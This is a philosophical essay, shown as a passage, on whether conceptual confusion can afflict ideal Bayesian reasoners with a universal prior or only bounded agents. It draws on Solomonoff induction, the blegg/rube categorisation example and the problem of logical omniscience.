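# Is conceptual confusion only possible for bounded agents?

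## What conceptual confusion is and how it differs from uncertainty

Conceptual confusion is thinking with concepts that do not fit their subject. For example, someone may treat two things as one, or try to answer a question that has no answer as posed. An uncertain person, by contrast, can say what the possibilities are but does not know which of them holds, like a traveller who wonders whether the train leaves at nine or ten. Someone who wonders what time of day it is on the Sun is confused, because the time of day at a place depends on where the Sun is in that place's sky, so the phrase has no definite meaning on the Sun itself.

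In the most idealised form of the Bayesian model of uncertainty, a reasoner has unlimited computation and starts from a universal prior, a distribution that gives some weight to every hypothesis a computer program can express. At first sight, such a reasoner seems to be only ever uncertain, never confused, so confusion looks like a by-product of limited resources. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what counts as confusion, since several other conditions feel much like it.

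### Credence, hypotheses and updating

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Someone who is 80 per cent confident that it will rain tomorrow has a credence of 0.8 in rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives two core norms for credences. Probabilism requires that credences in a set of mutually exclusive possibilities, one of which must hold, are never negative and sum to 1. Conditionalization requires a reasoner who learns some evidence to drop to zero their credence in every possibility the evidence rules out, then multiply the remaining credences by the same factor so that they again sum to 1. The factor must be the same because evidence that fits two possibilities equally well gives no reason to change the ratio of their credences.

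A hypothesis, in the sense that matters here, is a rule that assigns probabilities to everything the reasoner might observe. "The coin is fair" is a hypothesis, and it gives every particular sequence of ten flips a probability of 1/1024. For hypotheses of this kind, conditionalization yields Bayes' rule:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the credence in the hypothesis before the evidence (the prior), P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the average of P(E | H) over all the hypotheses, weighted by their priors. Suppose a reasoner has credence 1/2 that a coin is fair and 1/2 that it is double-headed. Seeing one head raises the credence in "double-headed" to 2/3, and seeing one tail would lower it to 0.

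A reasoner updates on surprising evidence in the same way as on unsurprising evidence, but the changes in credence are larger. In 1919, Arthur Eddington's eclipse expeditions observed the bending of light that general relativity predicts, which surprised the physics community. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, a reasoner who had been confident that light would not bend loses most of its credence in the zeroing step, then scales up the remainder steeply.

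An ideal reasoner is a Bayesian reasoner with unlimited computation, which updates exactly and misses no logical consequence of its beliefs. A bounded agent has limited time, memory or computation. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Bounded Rationality* illustrates the difference with an offer of £100 for naming the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The ideal reasoner can answer "181 and 457" because this follows from arithmetic it already accepts. Most people accept the same arithmetic but cannot find the factors in time. Chess is another example. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that either one side has a strategy that guarantees a win or both sides can force a draw, so two ideal reasoners who cared only about winning would agree to a draw, or one would resign, before the first move. Human players also know the rules, but they cannot do the calculation.

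### Surprise without confusion

One proposal would easily fit confusion into this model. A reader replying to Wei Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, an essay on what philosophy is, suggested that a Bayesian agent with a wide prior feels "confused" when new evidence makes its beliefs more spread out. The reader's example was a coin that lands heads a thousand times and then tails. The numbers are easy to calculate given a definite prior.

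A reasoner starts with a credence of 1/2 in "always heads" and 1/2 in "unknown bias", which treats every chance of heads between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A run of 1,000 heads has probability 1 under "always heads" and 1/1001 under "unknown bias" (the average of p¹⁰⁰⁰ as p runs from 0 to 1). After that run, Bayes' rule gives a credence of 1001/1002 in "always heads" and 1/1002 in "unknown bias". If the bias is unknown, the chance of a tail on the next flip is also 1/1002, by Laplace's rule of succession (the number of tails so far plus one, divided by the number of flips plus two). The reasoner's overall chance of a tail is the product, 1/1002², or about one in a million.

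When the coin then lands tails, the credence in "always heads" drops to zero and "unknown bias" gets all of it. The chance of another tail is now 2/1003, or about one in 500, some 2,000 times higher than it was one flip earlier. Before the tail, nearly all the reasoner's credence about the coin sat on a single value, a chance of heads of exactly 1. Now it covers a range of values around 0.998. A person would very likely say "I'm confused" at this point. The reader who proposed the case thought the feeling useful because it prompts an agent to stop exploiting what it thought it knew and explore for a while, and a gambler in this position would do well to bet less and watch. But this is ordinary uncertainty, even though it arrived suddenly, because the reasoner had the right hypothesis on its list from the start and the question of how often the coin lands heads made sense throughout.

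*Strictly confused*, a page on the mathematical explanation website Arbital, defines a related but more exact notion. Data leave a hypothesis "strictly confused" when it predicts them much worse than it should if it were true. Take the hypothesis that a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time. If it is true, it should typically assign a probability of around 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ to the sequence that turns up over 100 flips. If the flips come out half heads and half tails, it assigns that sequence only 5 × 10⁻⁵³, and the reasoner can tell that something is wrong before thinking of any rival hypothesis. But no sequence can leave the fair-coin hypothesis strictly confused, because it assigns every sequence of 100 flips the same probability, 2⁻¹⁰⁰. That includes a hundred straight heads and a repeating pattern of two tails and two heads, so somebody who never thinks of alternating pairs will get no warning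 from the fair-coin hypothesis itself. One commenter on the page proposed renaming the notion "unexpected surprise", because "strictly confused" suggests logical incoherence. That seems right, since the notion measures how badly a prediction went, and a prediction can go badly when all the concepts in it are in good order.

The feeling of confusion is distinct from the state of being confused, which people can be in while feeling comfortable. Vazard and Audrin (2022) argue in *The Noetic Feeling of Confusion* that the feeling comes from monitoring one's own thinking and signals that one may not be able to handle the task. Curiosity also responds to what is new and complex, but confusion adds the judgement that the thing is hard to understand. If this account is correct and "confusion" meant only the feeling, the question about ideal reasoners would be largely settled, since an agent with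 no cognitive limits has no use for a signal that it is near them. Whether such an agent could be in the state of confusion is a harder question.

### Proposed marks of conceptual confusion

Much of the recent vocabulary comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, MIRI's Nate Soares (2018) described the institute's aim as "deconfusion", which means reaching the point where one can think about a topic without "continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Soares was writing about MIRI's own field, but users of LessWrong, a discussion forum where the term caught on, apply it to any domain.

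Soares gives the example of wondering, at age ten, how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides, which would give 8 = 0. The confusion came from a concept of infinity that carried over the subtraction rule from finite numbers, so neither more evidence nor more careful algebra would have resolved it. Removing every number above 8 from the positive whole numbers leaves eight numbers, while removing the even numbers leaves infinitely many. Both cases take one infinite collection away from another, so "infinity minus infinity" has no single value. By age twenty, Soares could think about infinity without this confusion, having learned the concepts that Georg Cantor and later mathematicians worked out. Soares was not a better mathematician than the best of 1700, who in Soares's judgement had been just as confused about infinity as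 the ten-year-old.

This standard identifies a symptom, and somebody has to judge what counts as nonsense. Confused people can also be right about many things. Soares cites Michael Faraday, who discovered a wide range of electromagnetic phenomena by following intuitions that he could convey only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes, until James Clerk Maxwell put them into a few lines of mathematics. Not every failure to understand is conceptual confusion. A student who owns a clear textbook but has not read it yet will not understand the subject, though the student's existing concepts may be sound.

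One sign of a confused question, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Wrong Questions*, is that you can't imagine a concrete state of the world that would answer it. Nobody will ever know what Elizabeth I was thinking as she woke on her fortieth birthday, but anyone can imagine what an answer would be like, so the question is clear and only the evidence is missing. By contrast, two people who disagree about whether a tree that falls in a deserted forest makes a sound can agree about every vibration in the air and everything that anyone experiences. No further fact about the world would make either of them right, because they differ only over whether "sound" means the vibrations or the experience of hearing them.

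The cue is good but can mislead, because what people can imagine depends on which hypotheses they have. Someone in 1750 who heard that news had crossed an ocean in under a second might have been unable to picture any state of the world that would explain it. The question "How did it get here?" would still have had a good answer, but the person lacked the idea of radio.

Wei Dai's proposal has a similar difficulty. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* describes philosophy as what people do when they try to answer "confusing questions", those for which they have no other established method. People often meet such questions when a case falls outside their experience, such as whether moral concern should extend to insects. But a question can lack a method for more than one reason. The essay also compares philosophy to a very slow general-purpose problem solver, and suggests that the problems it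 handles may have high computational complexity. To the extent that this is true, people find these problems confusing because they lack enough computing power, and an ideal reasoner would already have the answers.

The last mark of conceptual confusion is treating two things as one. Unnsteinsson (2016), in *Confusion is corruptive belief in false identity*, describes a dog that chases two similar rabbits but sees only one at a time. When the rabbits change places behind a rock, the dog takes them for a single animal. The opposite mistake is to take one thing for two, as a dog does when it sees the reflection of the bone in its mouth and thinks there is another bone in the pond. Neither dog doubts how many things there are. The one chasing rabbits may be uncertain where "the rabbit" will come out, but it combines what it learns about both animals, so if one limps, it will expect the other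 to limp. Unnsteinsson takes such confusion to be a false belief about identity, a view that Joseph Camp (2002) rejects.

### Telling four conditions apart

All these marks identify something real, but a person who lacks evidence, time or ideas can show several of them even when their concepts have no defect. So in any puzzling case, it helps to ask what the reasoner is missing.

| Condition | Example | What would settle the matter |
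|---|---|---|
| Lacking evidence | Elizabeth I's thoughts on waking | An observation or a surviving record |
| Lacking computation | The factors of 82,717 in ten seconds | Further calculation from what the agent already believes |
| Lacking a hypothesis | A coin that alternates pairs of tails and heads, for someone who has only considered biased and fair coins | A possibility to which the agent's prior gave no weight |
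| Facing an ill-defined question | Whether the unheard tree makes a sound | Nothing, until somebody fixes the terms further |

Ordinary uncertainty is a lack of evidence. An ideal reasoner can have it too, and handles it by updating. But an ideal reasoner has unlimited computation by definition, so any confusion it has must come from a missing hypothesis or an ill-defined question.

A person can overlook a possibility because they lack a hypothesis or because they haven't done the computation that would reveal it. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, use the term "limited awareness" for an incomplete grasp of the relevant possibilities. Their example is someone who chooses a career by weighing pay, hours, prestige and social benefit, and leaves out something else that could matter a great deal. This person lacks a hypothesis in the strict sense only if no amount of thinking with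 their existing prior would give the omitted consideration any weight. A forum post, *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, describes a person who already knows that people who give up beef partly switch to smaller animals, and that smaller animals spend more days in bad factory-farm conditions for each calorie they provide. Somebody then points out that a campaign against beef may increase the total number of such days. This follows from what the person already knew, even though it feels new to them, and an ideal reasoner with the same knowledge would have taken it into account from the start.

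A reasoner can face an ill-defined question without being confused. One listener, asked whether the tree makes a sound, replies that the air vibrates and nobody has an auditory experience, and that there is nothing more to find out. LessWrong's *Dissolving the question* calls this dissolving a question, which means resolving the confusion around it without giving an answer. Another listener assigns a credence of 0.6 to the tree making a sound and sends for a recording device. The device registers the vibrations, which nobody had doubted, so the listener has no reason to raise or lower the 0.6. This listener is confused because they treat the question as though some fact would settle it.

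A reasoner may still be uncertain about what the person asking meant. It can have a credence of 0.9 that they meant vibrations, and it can find out by asking, but this is a belief about the speaker, not the tree. Yudkowsky argues that dissolving a wrong question takes more than separating the senses of a word, because one must also understand the process in one's own mind that made it look like a question. That is sound advice for people who have found the question puzzling. But a reasoner that kept the two senses apart from the start has no such process in itself to find, and it was not confused about the tree even if it has no idea why the question puzzles anyone else.

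## The argument that a universal prior rules out confusion

A reasoner with a narrow prior can fail in a way that no amount of evidence can fix, because updating never gives credence to a possibility that started with none. The universal prior is meant to prevent this failure by including every computable hypothesis. The argument that it also prevents confusion rests on a short piece of mathematics, which is easiest to follow with only three hypotheses.

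### A mixture of three rules

Suppose a reasoner is about to watch a sequence of 0s and 1s and considers three rules. It assigns a credence of 1/2 to "all 0s", 1/4 to "alternating" (0101 and so on), and 1/4 to "fair coin", under which each digit has a probability of 1/2 whatever came before. The reasoner's prediction is the average of the three rules' predictions, weighted by these credences, which is called a mixture. For the first digit, the mixture gives 0 a probability of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8, or 7/8.

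To measure how well the predictions go, take the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A prediction that gave the outcome a probability of 1 costs nothing, a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and a probability of 1/1024 costs ten. If the sequence runs 0101, the credences and losses develop like this:

| Digits so far | "All 0s" | "Alternating" | "Fair coin" | Probability the mixture gave the latest digit | Loss on that digit, in bits |
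|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | | |
| 0 | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| 01 | 0 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 5/14 | 1.49 |
| 010 | 0 | 8/9 | 1/9 | 9/10 | 0.15 |
| 0101 | 0 | 16/17 | 1/17 | 17/18 | 0.08 |

Most of the loss comes at the second digit, which eliminates the rule the reasoner thought most likely. After four digits, the reasoner has a credence of 16/17 in "alternating", gives a probability of 33/34 that the next digit is 0, and has lost about 1.91 bits in total. Someone certain of "alternating" from the start would have lost nothing, but the reasoner's total never reaches 2 bits, however long the alternation continues.

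The same reasoner does badly if the sequence is 0011 repeated. The second digit rules out "alternating" and the third rules out "all 0s", so "fair coin" gets a credence of 1 and keeps it. From then on, the reasoner loses one bit per digit to anyone who has noticed the pattern, or about a million bits after a million digits. Further updating won't help, because the pattern was never among its hypotheses.

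### From three rules to every program

The obvious remedy is to list more hypotheses. In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed methods of prediction that amount to listing every rule a computer could follow. A hypothesis can then be a program that takes the digits so far and outputs a probability for the next one. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, a dialogue by Yudkowsky, uses Laplace's rule of succession as an example. This rule gives an initial 0 a probability of 1/2 and another 0 after it a probability of 2/3, so the sequence 00 gets 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 and 01 gets 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. The same multiplication gives a probability for every finite sequence under any such program.

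Every program is a finite string of symbols, so one can list them all, shortest first. The list is infinite and the weights must sum to no more than 1, so they cannot all be equal. At most a thousand programs can have a weight of 1/1000 or more. Usually, longer programs get less weight. If programs are written in binary so that no complete program is the beginning of another, a program L digits long gets a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each digit. Since no run of tosses can produce two different programs, the weights sum to no more than 1. A program ten digits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight.

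Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that such a prior satisfies two old maxims, Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the observations and William of Ockham's preference for the simplest. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that the proofs of the method's reliability require only that every hypothesis have some positive weight, so the preference for short programs is not what makes it reliable.

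"Unlimited computation" has to mean more than unlimited speed here. Some programs run for ever without producing their next probability, and no ordinary computer, however fast, can identify all of them. A reasoner that mixes only the programs that never get stuck therefore needs abilities that no computer has. Solomonoff's better-known version, which Leonid Levin made rigorous, keeps the programs that get stuck, so its probabilities may sum to less than 1. Its predictions are not computable either.

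A reasoner with a universal prior gives some credence to every computable hypothesis from the start, so it never has to invent one. A person in 1750 could lack the idea of radio, but an ideal reasoner at that date would already have had some credence, however tiny, in programs that simulate electromagnetic waves. Where a person would have a new idea, this reasoner would change its credence in a hypothesis it already had.

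### Dominance, the loss bound and convergence

Write M(x) for the probability that the mixture gives to a sequence x, H(x) for the probability that one of its hypotheses gives, and w for that hypothesis's starting weight. M(x) is a sum in which w × H(x) is one term, and none of the terms is negative. So for every sequence:

M(x) ≥ w × H(x)

This property is dominance. To get from there to a statement about losses, note that the probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities given to its digits in turn. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the total log loss over the sequence is simply −log M(x) for the mixture and −log H(x) for the hypothesis. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides of the inequality reverses it and gives:

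−log M(x) ≤ −log H(x) + (−log w)

The mixture's total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis on its list by at most −log w, where w is the hypothesis's weight. In the toy example, "alternating" had a weight of 1/4, so the mixture's total loss could exceed its loss by at most −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits. For a hypothesis with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the limit is 100 bits, however long the sequence is.

The reasoner uses up one bit of that allowance each time it gives the outcome half the probability that the hypothesis gave. Arbital applies this to a human infant, loosely assuming that its innate brain wiring amounts to a 75-megabyte program. That is 600 million bits, while a high-definition video feed delivers about four billion bits a second. So even if the infant could predict every pixel and the mixture had to guess, the infant would lose its head start in under a fifth of a second. The dialogue puts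 an adult brain at roughly a petabyte, and by the same calculation an adult's head start would last about 23 days.

The bound limits the mixture's total extra log loss relative to a hypothesis, but not when that loss occurs. All 100 bits could come late in the sequence, or from a single prediction where the mixture gave the outcome 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the probability that the hypothesis did.

The proof assumes nothing about where the sequence comes from. In the mailing-list discussion *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, Dai (2009) described a hostile case in which a being with superhuman computing power works out which digit the mixture considers more likely and always supplies the other one. The reasoner's best guess is then wrong every time. Somebody who always guesses 0 is right whenever the reasoner guesses 1, and their lead in correct guesses grows without limit. Yudkowsky replied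 that the bound on log loss still holds, because the reasoner's probabilities would move ever closer to 1/2 and its total log loss would exceed that of a fair-coin predictor by only a finite amount. Both were right, since Dai was counting wrong guesses and Yudkowsky was measuring log loss. A reasoner forced to make all-or-nothing bets would do badly in this world, but it would end up almost exactly undecided about each digit rather than confidently mistaken.

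A further result, the convergence theorem, does assume something about the source, namely that one of the hypotheses on the list generates the sequence. The mixture's predictions then get arbitrarily close to that hypothesis's own with probability 1. Sterkenburg derives this from dominance and a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. When the source is a fair coin, the reasoner ends up giving each side a probability close to 1/2, so it remains uncertain to the right degree. When the source is a program that prints a fixed sequence, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) bounds the number of wrong guesses by a multiple of the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence. Changing the programming language changes that bound only by a constant.

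The theorem guarantees correct predictions, but not a correct account of the source. If two programs always give the same probabilities, the ratio between the credences in them never changes from its prior value.

### The argument in steps

With these results in hand, the case against confusion in an ideal reasoner goes as follows.

1. Any set of concepts that somebody can use yields predictions, and any defect in the concepts that matters will make the predictions worse.
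2. Every computable way of making predictions is in the mixture, with a weight above zero.
3. As evidence comes in, credence moves to the ways of predicting that work, and the total cost of having taken the others seriously has a fixed limit.
4. An ideal reasoner overlooks no consequence of what it believes.
5. So the only thing it can lack is evidence, and to lack evidence is to be uncertain, not confused.

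The argument handles the standard examples of confusion well. In one, a dog mistakes two rabbits for one. The mixture has programs that model a single rabbit and programs that model a pair. If only one of the rabbits limps, the single-rabbit programs will predict limps that don't appear, and they will lose credence. In another, a ten-year-old's concept of infinity led to 8 = 0. A program that did all its arithmetic by such a rule would soon make wrong predictions about somebody counting apples. In both cases the reasoner needs no special insight into concepts, because ordinary updating removes bad concepts along with every other poor predictor.

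The unheard tree is a different sort of case, because no observation bears on whether there was "really" a sound. The reasoner predicts what a recording device will register and what each party to the dispute will say next. It never has to form a credence about that further question, so it can't get stuck on it.

That treatment depends on turning questions into forecasts, which defenders of the universal prior do deliberately. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that any induction problem can be restated as predicting how a sequence continues, and that only the predictions matter to someone making decisions, not the models behind them. In the Arbital dialogue, a sceptical computer scientist asks for the prior probability that Canada will invade the United States. The answer starts with everything the scientist has ever seen or heard, down to the raw signals from the retina. The question then becomes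 how likely it is that the visual signals will contain a news headline announcing the invasion within the next 300 million seconds (about nine and a half years).

### "The human is in there somewhere"

The mixture contains every computable way of predicting. If the brain's workings are computable, this includes a program that reasons exactly as a person does, even when that person is thinking about things no computer could calculate. Mathematicians, for example, reason about problems for which they have proved that no general algorithm exists. In the 2009 discussion, Dai objected that Solomonoff's prior assumes a computable universe, when nobody knows that the universe is computable. Yudkowsky answered that the prior is better understood as an attempt to match any computable way of reasoning about the universe. The Arbital dialogue later gave the example that the mixture contains an exact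 copy of the mathematician Terence Tao, which makes it possible to prove theorems about how the mixture would compare with him.

In 2010, Dai returned to the subject with the case of a black box that seems to solve problems no computer can solve. Dai got a similar reply, which was that a reasoner with a universal prior would predict the box as well as any human could, since "the human is in there somewhere". A critic objected that working out what a human would say is not the same as believing it. That is true, but if the human's forecasts keep coming true, the reasoner also gives more credence to the program that makes the same forecasts, and its own forecasts move towards the human's.

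Dai accepted that a computable human could not beat the universal prior at predicting, but pointed out that a person can define probabilities by a formula that no program could evaluate at every step, and still prove that one bet has a higher expected payoff than another. That person can choose well without producing numerical forecasts like the mixture's. So Yudkowsky's defence works for reasoning that ends in numerical forecasts of observations, but it is less clear that it works for reasoning that ends in a choice.

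Having every human in the mixture is also awkward, because some of them are confused. One program copies the child who thinks that 8 = 0, and another copies someone who assigns a credence of 0.6 to the tree's having made a sound. These programs lose weight only if the confusion makes their forecasts worse. If the person puzzled by the tree is otherwise an excellent forecaster, the program that copies them will do very well. Whether this makes the reasoner confused depends on whether a muddle that never affects any forecast counts as confusion. The argument's opening premise implies that such a muddle doesn't matter, but much philosophy assumes that it does.

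### Premises open to attack

That premise is a problem even for people with no interest in philosophy, because it treats every real question as a question about future observations. Rathmanner and Hutter use "future observations" broadly, to include past events that come to light later, but many never will. If no future observation depends on what Elizabeth I was thinking as she woke one morning, a reasoner concerned only with forecasts has no more use for that question than for the one about the tree, even though only the question about the queen has an answer.

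A defender could suggest looking for the answer inside the programs in the mixture that simulate Tudor England in detail, but a program is a string of digits with no labels, so the reasoner would have to decide which parts of the computation count as a queen and which as a thought. These are questions about which concepts fit, and converting everything into forecasts was supposed to make them unnecessary.

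The claim that the hypotheses cover everything is also open to doubt. Sterkenburg argues that we make a substantive assumption about nature, and one that is hard to evaluate, if we suppose that every sequence we meet has a computable source. He quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that, as far as anyone knows, nature is not bound by the computability restrictions that bind statisticians. Yudkowsky avoids this assumption by claiming only that the mixture will match every computable predictor, whatever the universe is like. The mixture is then an ideal, and a diagonal argument by Hilary Putnam shows that no computable predictor can equal it. Its starting weights still depend on the choice of programming language.

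Finally, all of the theorems assume that the reasoner is outside the sequence, so the probabilities it assigns have no effect on the digits that follow. Real observers are part of the world they observe. The sceptic in the Arbital dialogue points out that what a robot's camera shows will depend on where the robot decides to go, and that alcohol acts on a person's neurons directly, not through the senses. The dialogue defers the question of choices to AIXI, an ideal agent designed by Marcus Hutter that combines a universal prior with a rule for choosing actions by expected reward, but AIXI is also separate from the environment it models. If a reasoner is part of the world, some of the facts it wants to predict are about its own predictions. The mixture is not computable, so no program on its list can exactly simulate a world that contains it.

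### Whether the ideal reasoner thinks at all

Someone could accept every premise and still doubt that the conclusion is about anything we would recognise as reasoning. In *Against strong bayesianism*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo criticises the view that ideal Bayesian reasoning is the standard by which to understand less capable minds. He starts from Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that consists only of a gigantic lookup table. If the table contained the best possible action for every series of inputs that could arrive over the next million years, the machine would behave like a superintelligence for all that time, but studying it would teach us nothing about thinking, because it doesn't think. Ngo warns more generally that the "idealised version" of a process may be a different type of thing from the process. On this view, an ideal Bayesian reasoner simulates every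 possible universe and discards those that don't match its observations, which isn't thinking either.

If Ngo is right, the ideal reasoner's freedom from confusion is not much of an achievement. Lookup tables and stones are never confused either, because they have no concepts that could fit badly.

Readers of the essay replied that science depends on idealisations of this sort. Thermodynamics describes the limit of infinitely many particles and still applies to a kettle. One reader compared Solomonoff's method to the Carnot engine, a theoretical engine of maximum efficiency that nobody can build but every engine designer should know about. Ngo answered that it is hard to say in general which idealisations help, and that people easily overrate the relevance of the best available mathematics when nothing has been shown to work in practice.

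The Carnot comparison is weaker than it looks. Carnot's theory sets a single maximum efficiency for given temperatures, so one can measure how far a real engine falls short of it. But Sterkenburg shows that any computable prediction method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's ideal, given a suitable choice of programming language and computational limits. Being "closer to the ideal" therefore gives hardly any guidance until someone has fixed those choices on other grounds.

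Yudkowsky's dialogue offers a different reason to care about the ideal. Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine with enough computing power could play perfectly by searching every possible continuation. The method was far too slow to use, but Shannon did not share Poe's confusion about what playing chess by machine would involve. Similarly, the dialogue suggests that someone who can say how to form accurate beliefs with unlimited computation has understood the task.

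LessWrong commenters on Yudkowsky's *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (2021) found the parallel between Shannon's chess method and Solomonoff's method imperfect. Shannon's search is finite, and a cut-down version could run on a real machine and beat some beginners, whereas Solomonoff's method needs infinite computation. Another commenter pointed out that one can fully understand what it means to find the maximum of a function over an infinite domain even though no algorithm can do it in general, so the lack of an algorithm is not always a sign of confusion. In any case, Shannon's method cleared up people's confusion about chess machines, so the example is a good reason to study ideal reasoners, but it doesn't show that such a reasoner could not be confused.

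The best answer to Ngo on that point is that Blockhead is a poor model of the mixture. Somebody must have worked out all the right actions before loading them into Blockhead's table, whereas the universal prior contains no information about which world is actual, and the reasoner has to learn that from evidence. And if the mixture contains a copy of Terence Tao, then some thinking does go on inside it. Another of Ngo's readers remarked that simulating future worlds certainly feels like thinking.

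Ngo's description does fit the outermost step, where the reasoner averages over all the programs and adjusts their weights. That step involves no concepts of rabbits, sounds or infinity, only probabilities of digits. The programs contain the concepts, both good and bad, and the reasoner never has to settle on any of them. It can keep using many incompatible ways of dividing up the world as long as each predicts well, which a person with limited brainpower and a few minutes to decide cannot do.

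## How limited computation produces confusion

A bounded agent saves effort by settling on a few categories and reasoning with those. Yudkowsky's 2008 essays *Neural Categories* and *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside* use a toy example to explain how this can leave a mind with a question that has no answer.

### A shortcut that leaves a question behind

In the example, factory workers sort objects from a conveyor belt. Typical "bleggs" are blue, egg-shaped and furry, glow in the dark and contain vanadium. Typical "rubes" are red, cube-shaped and smooth, don't glow and contain palladium. A sorter wants to predict an object's unchecked features from the ones already checked.

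One design for the sorter's mind links every feature to every other, and strengthens a link whenever its two features appear together. Five features need ten links (5 × 4 / 2). If an object is egg-shaped and furry but reddish purple, its shape strengthens the prediction of a glow and its colour weakens it. These influences pass back and forth until the network settles, here predicting a glow and vanadium. No part of the network stands for "blegg". The network can be slow to settle, and may never do so. It can also count evidence twice, since a tentative prediction of a glow strengthens the prediction of vanadium, which then strengthens the prediction of a glow.

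A design that needs less computation links each feature only to a central unit for "blegg or rube", which takes five links. The observed features push the central unit towards one category, and the unit then predicts all the other features in a single step. This loses some detail. Suppose that red objects never glow, but that red furry ones are otherwise like bleggs. The pairwise network can record this with a strong link between colour and glow, which the central-unit network lacks. Neither design easily handles a case where two features together indicate palladium although each on its own indicates vanadium.

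A full joint distribution, which lists the probability of every possible combination of features, handles all these cases. Five two-valued features have 32 combinations and require 31 probabilities, since the probabilities sum to 1 and the last can be worked out from the rest, but the number of combinations doubles with each two-valued feature added.

| Design | Numbers to store for 5 features | For 30 features | What can still vary once every feature is known |
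|---|---|---|---|
| Each feature linked to a central unit | 5 | 30 | The central unit |
| Each pair of features linked | 10 | 435 | Nothing |
| Full joint distribution | 31 | 1,073,741,823 | Nothing |

About 2 per cent of the blue egg-shaped objects contain palladium. Someone who asks whether one of these is a blegg may want to know which bin it belongs in (the rube bin, because of the metal) or whether it will glow (it very probably will). Even after they have checked all its features, the central unit in the network that needs less computation can still take either value. To a mind built that way, it feels as if they have yet to find out whether the object is *really* a blegg. A mind built on the pairwise network would have no question left. Yudkowsky explains the dispute about the unheard tree in the same way, and also the dispute about Pluto between people who agree on its orbit, shape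 and mass. In his view, even the reply "it depends on how you define 'planet'" comes from the design with a central unit, because it is about how to wire that unit.

A reasoner with the full joint distribution would have no leftover question about these five features either. Once it has observed them all, it assigns a credence of 1 to one combination and 0 to the other 31. However, a commenter on *Neural Categories* pointed out that clusters of features usually have a common cause. Perhaps one geological process makes bleggs and another makes rubes. Then "Is it really a blegg?" is a fair question about where the object came from.

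Suppose two mines supply equal numbers of objects, and each feature independently takes its blegg form in 98 per cent of the objects from the first mine and 2 per cent of those from the second. Each blegg-like feature then multiplies the odds on the first mine by 49, and each rube-like feature divides them by 49. For a blue, furry, glowing egg with palladium inside, the odds on the first mine are 49³, or about 118,000 to 1. The remaining doubt is ordinary uncertainty about where the object came from, which a delivery note could remove.

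So the central unit may stand for a further fact, such as the object's origin, or for nothing beyond the features themselves. A question seems to remain open either way. A reasoner that has a credence for every combination of facts, including origins, can't confuse the two cases, but a mind that relies on the shortcut has to work out which case it is in. According to Yudkowsky, people find this hard because they see a planet or hear a sound without noticing that they are applying a category.

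The leftover question comes from the shortcut, and limited computation is only the reason for taking it. A five-feature pairwise network is very small but never has a leftover question, while a machine with unlimited computation could have one if somebody attached a pointless central unit to it. The explanation also doesn't require brains to be wired like the network with a central unit. One commenter, with more recent neuroscience in mind, thought the cortex was more like a sparse version of the pairwise network. Another replied that someone who sees a sliver of a drink can and guesses what the far side looks like seems to do it by first concluding "this is a Coke can". If people make even some of their inferences through such intermediate categories, they can get leftover questions.

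### Not knowing what follows from what one believes

Bounded agents also save effort by leaving most consequences of their beliefs unexamined. Standard Bayesian theory doesn't allow this, because it requires logical omniscience, or certainty of every logical truth and awareness of every consequence of one's beliefs. This requirement follows from the rule that if A implies B, the credence in B can't be lower than the credence in A, since B holds in every case in which A does. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) apply the rule to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it is true in every case in which 1 + 1 = 2, since π is the same in all of them, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

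In *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967), Ian Hacking considers a person who must bet money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory of personal probability, this person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Daniel Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), finds the theory's treatment of logical ignorance absurd. In his view, not knowing the smallest prime above a million (1,000,003) should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

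Garber argues that the demand for logical omniscience also distorts the Bayesian account of ordinary science. In 1915 Albert Einstein supported his new theory of gravity by showing that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for more than half a century. Write h for Einstein's theory and e for the oddity. Since e was already certain, P(e) and P(e | h) both equal 1, and Bayes' rule gives P(h | e) = P(h), so the old evidence should not have changed Einstein's confidence. The philosopher Clark Glymour first raised this difficulty. According to Garber, Einstein's confidence rose because he learned that h *entails* e. A logically omniscient reasoner can never make that discovery, because it takes account of everything a theory entails as soon as it considers the theory.

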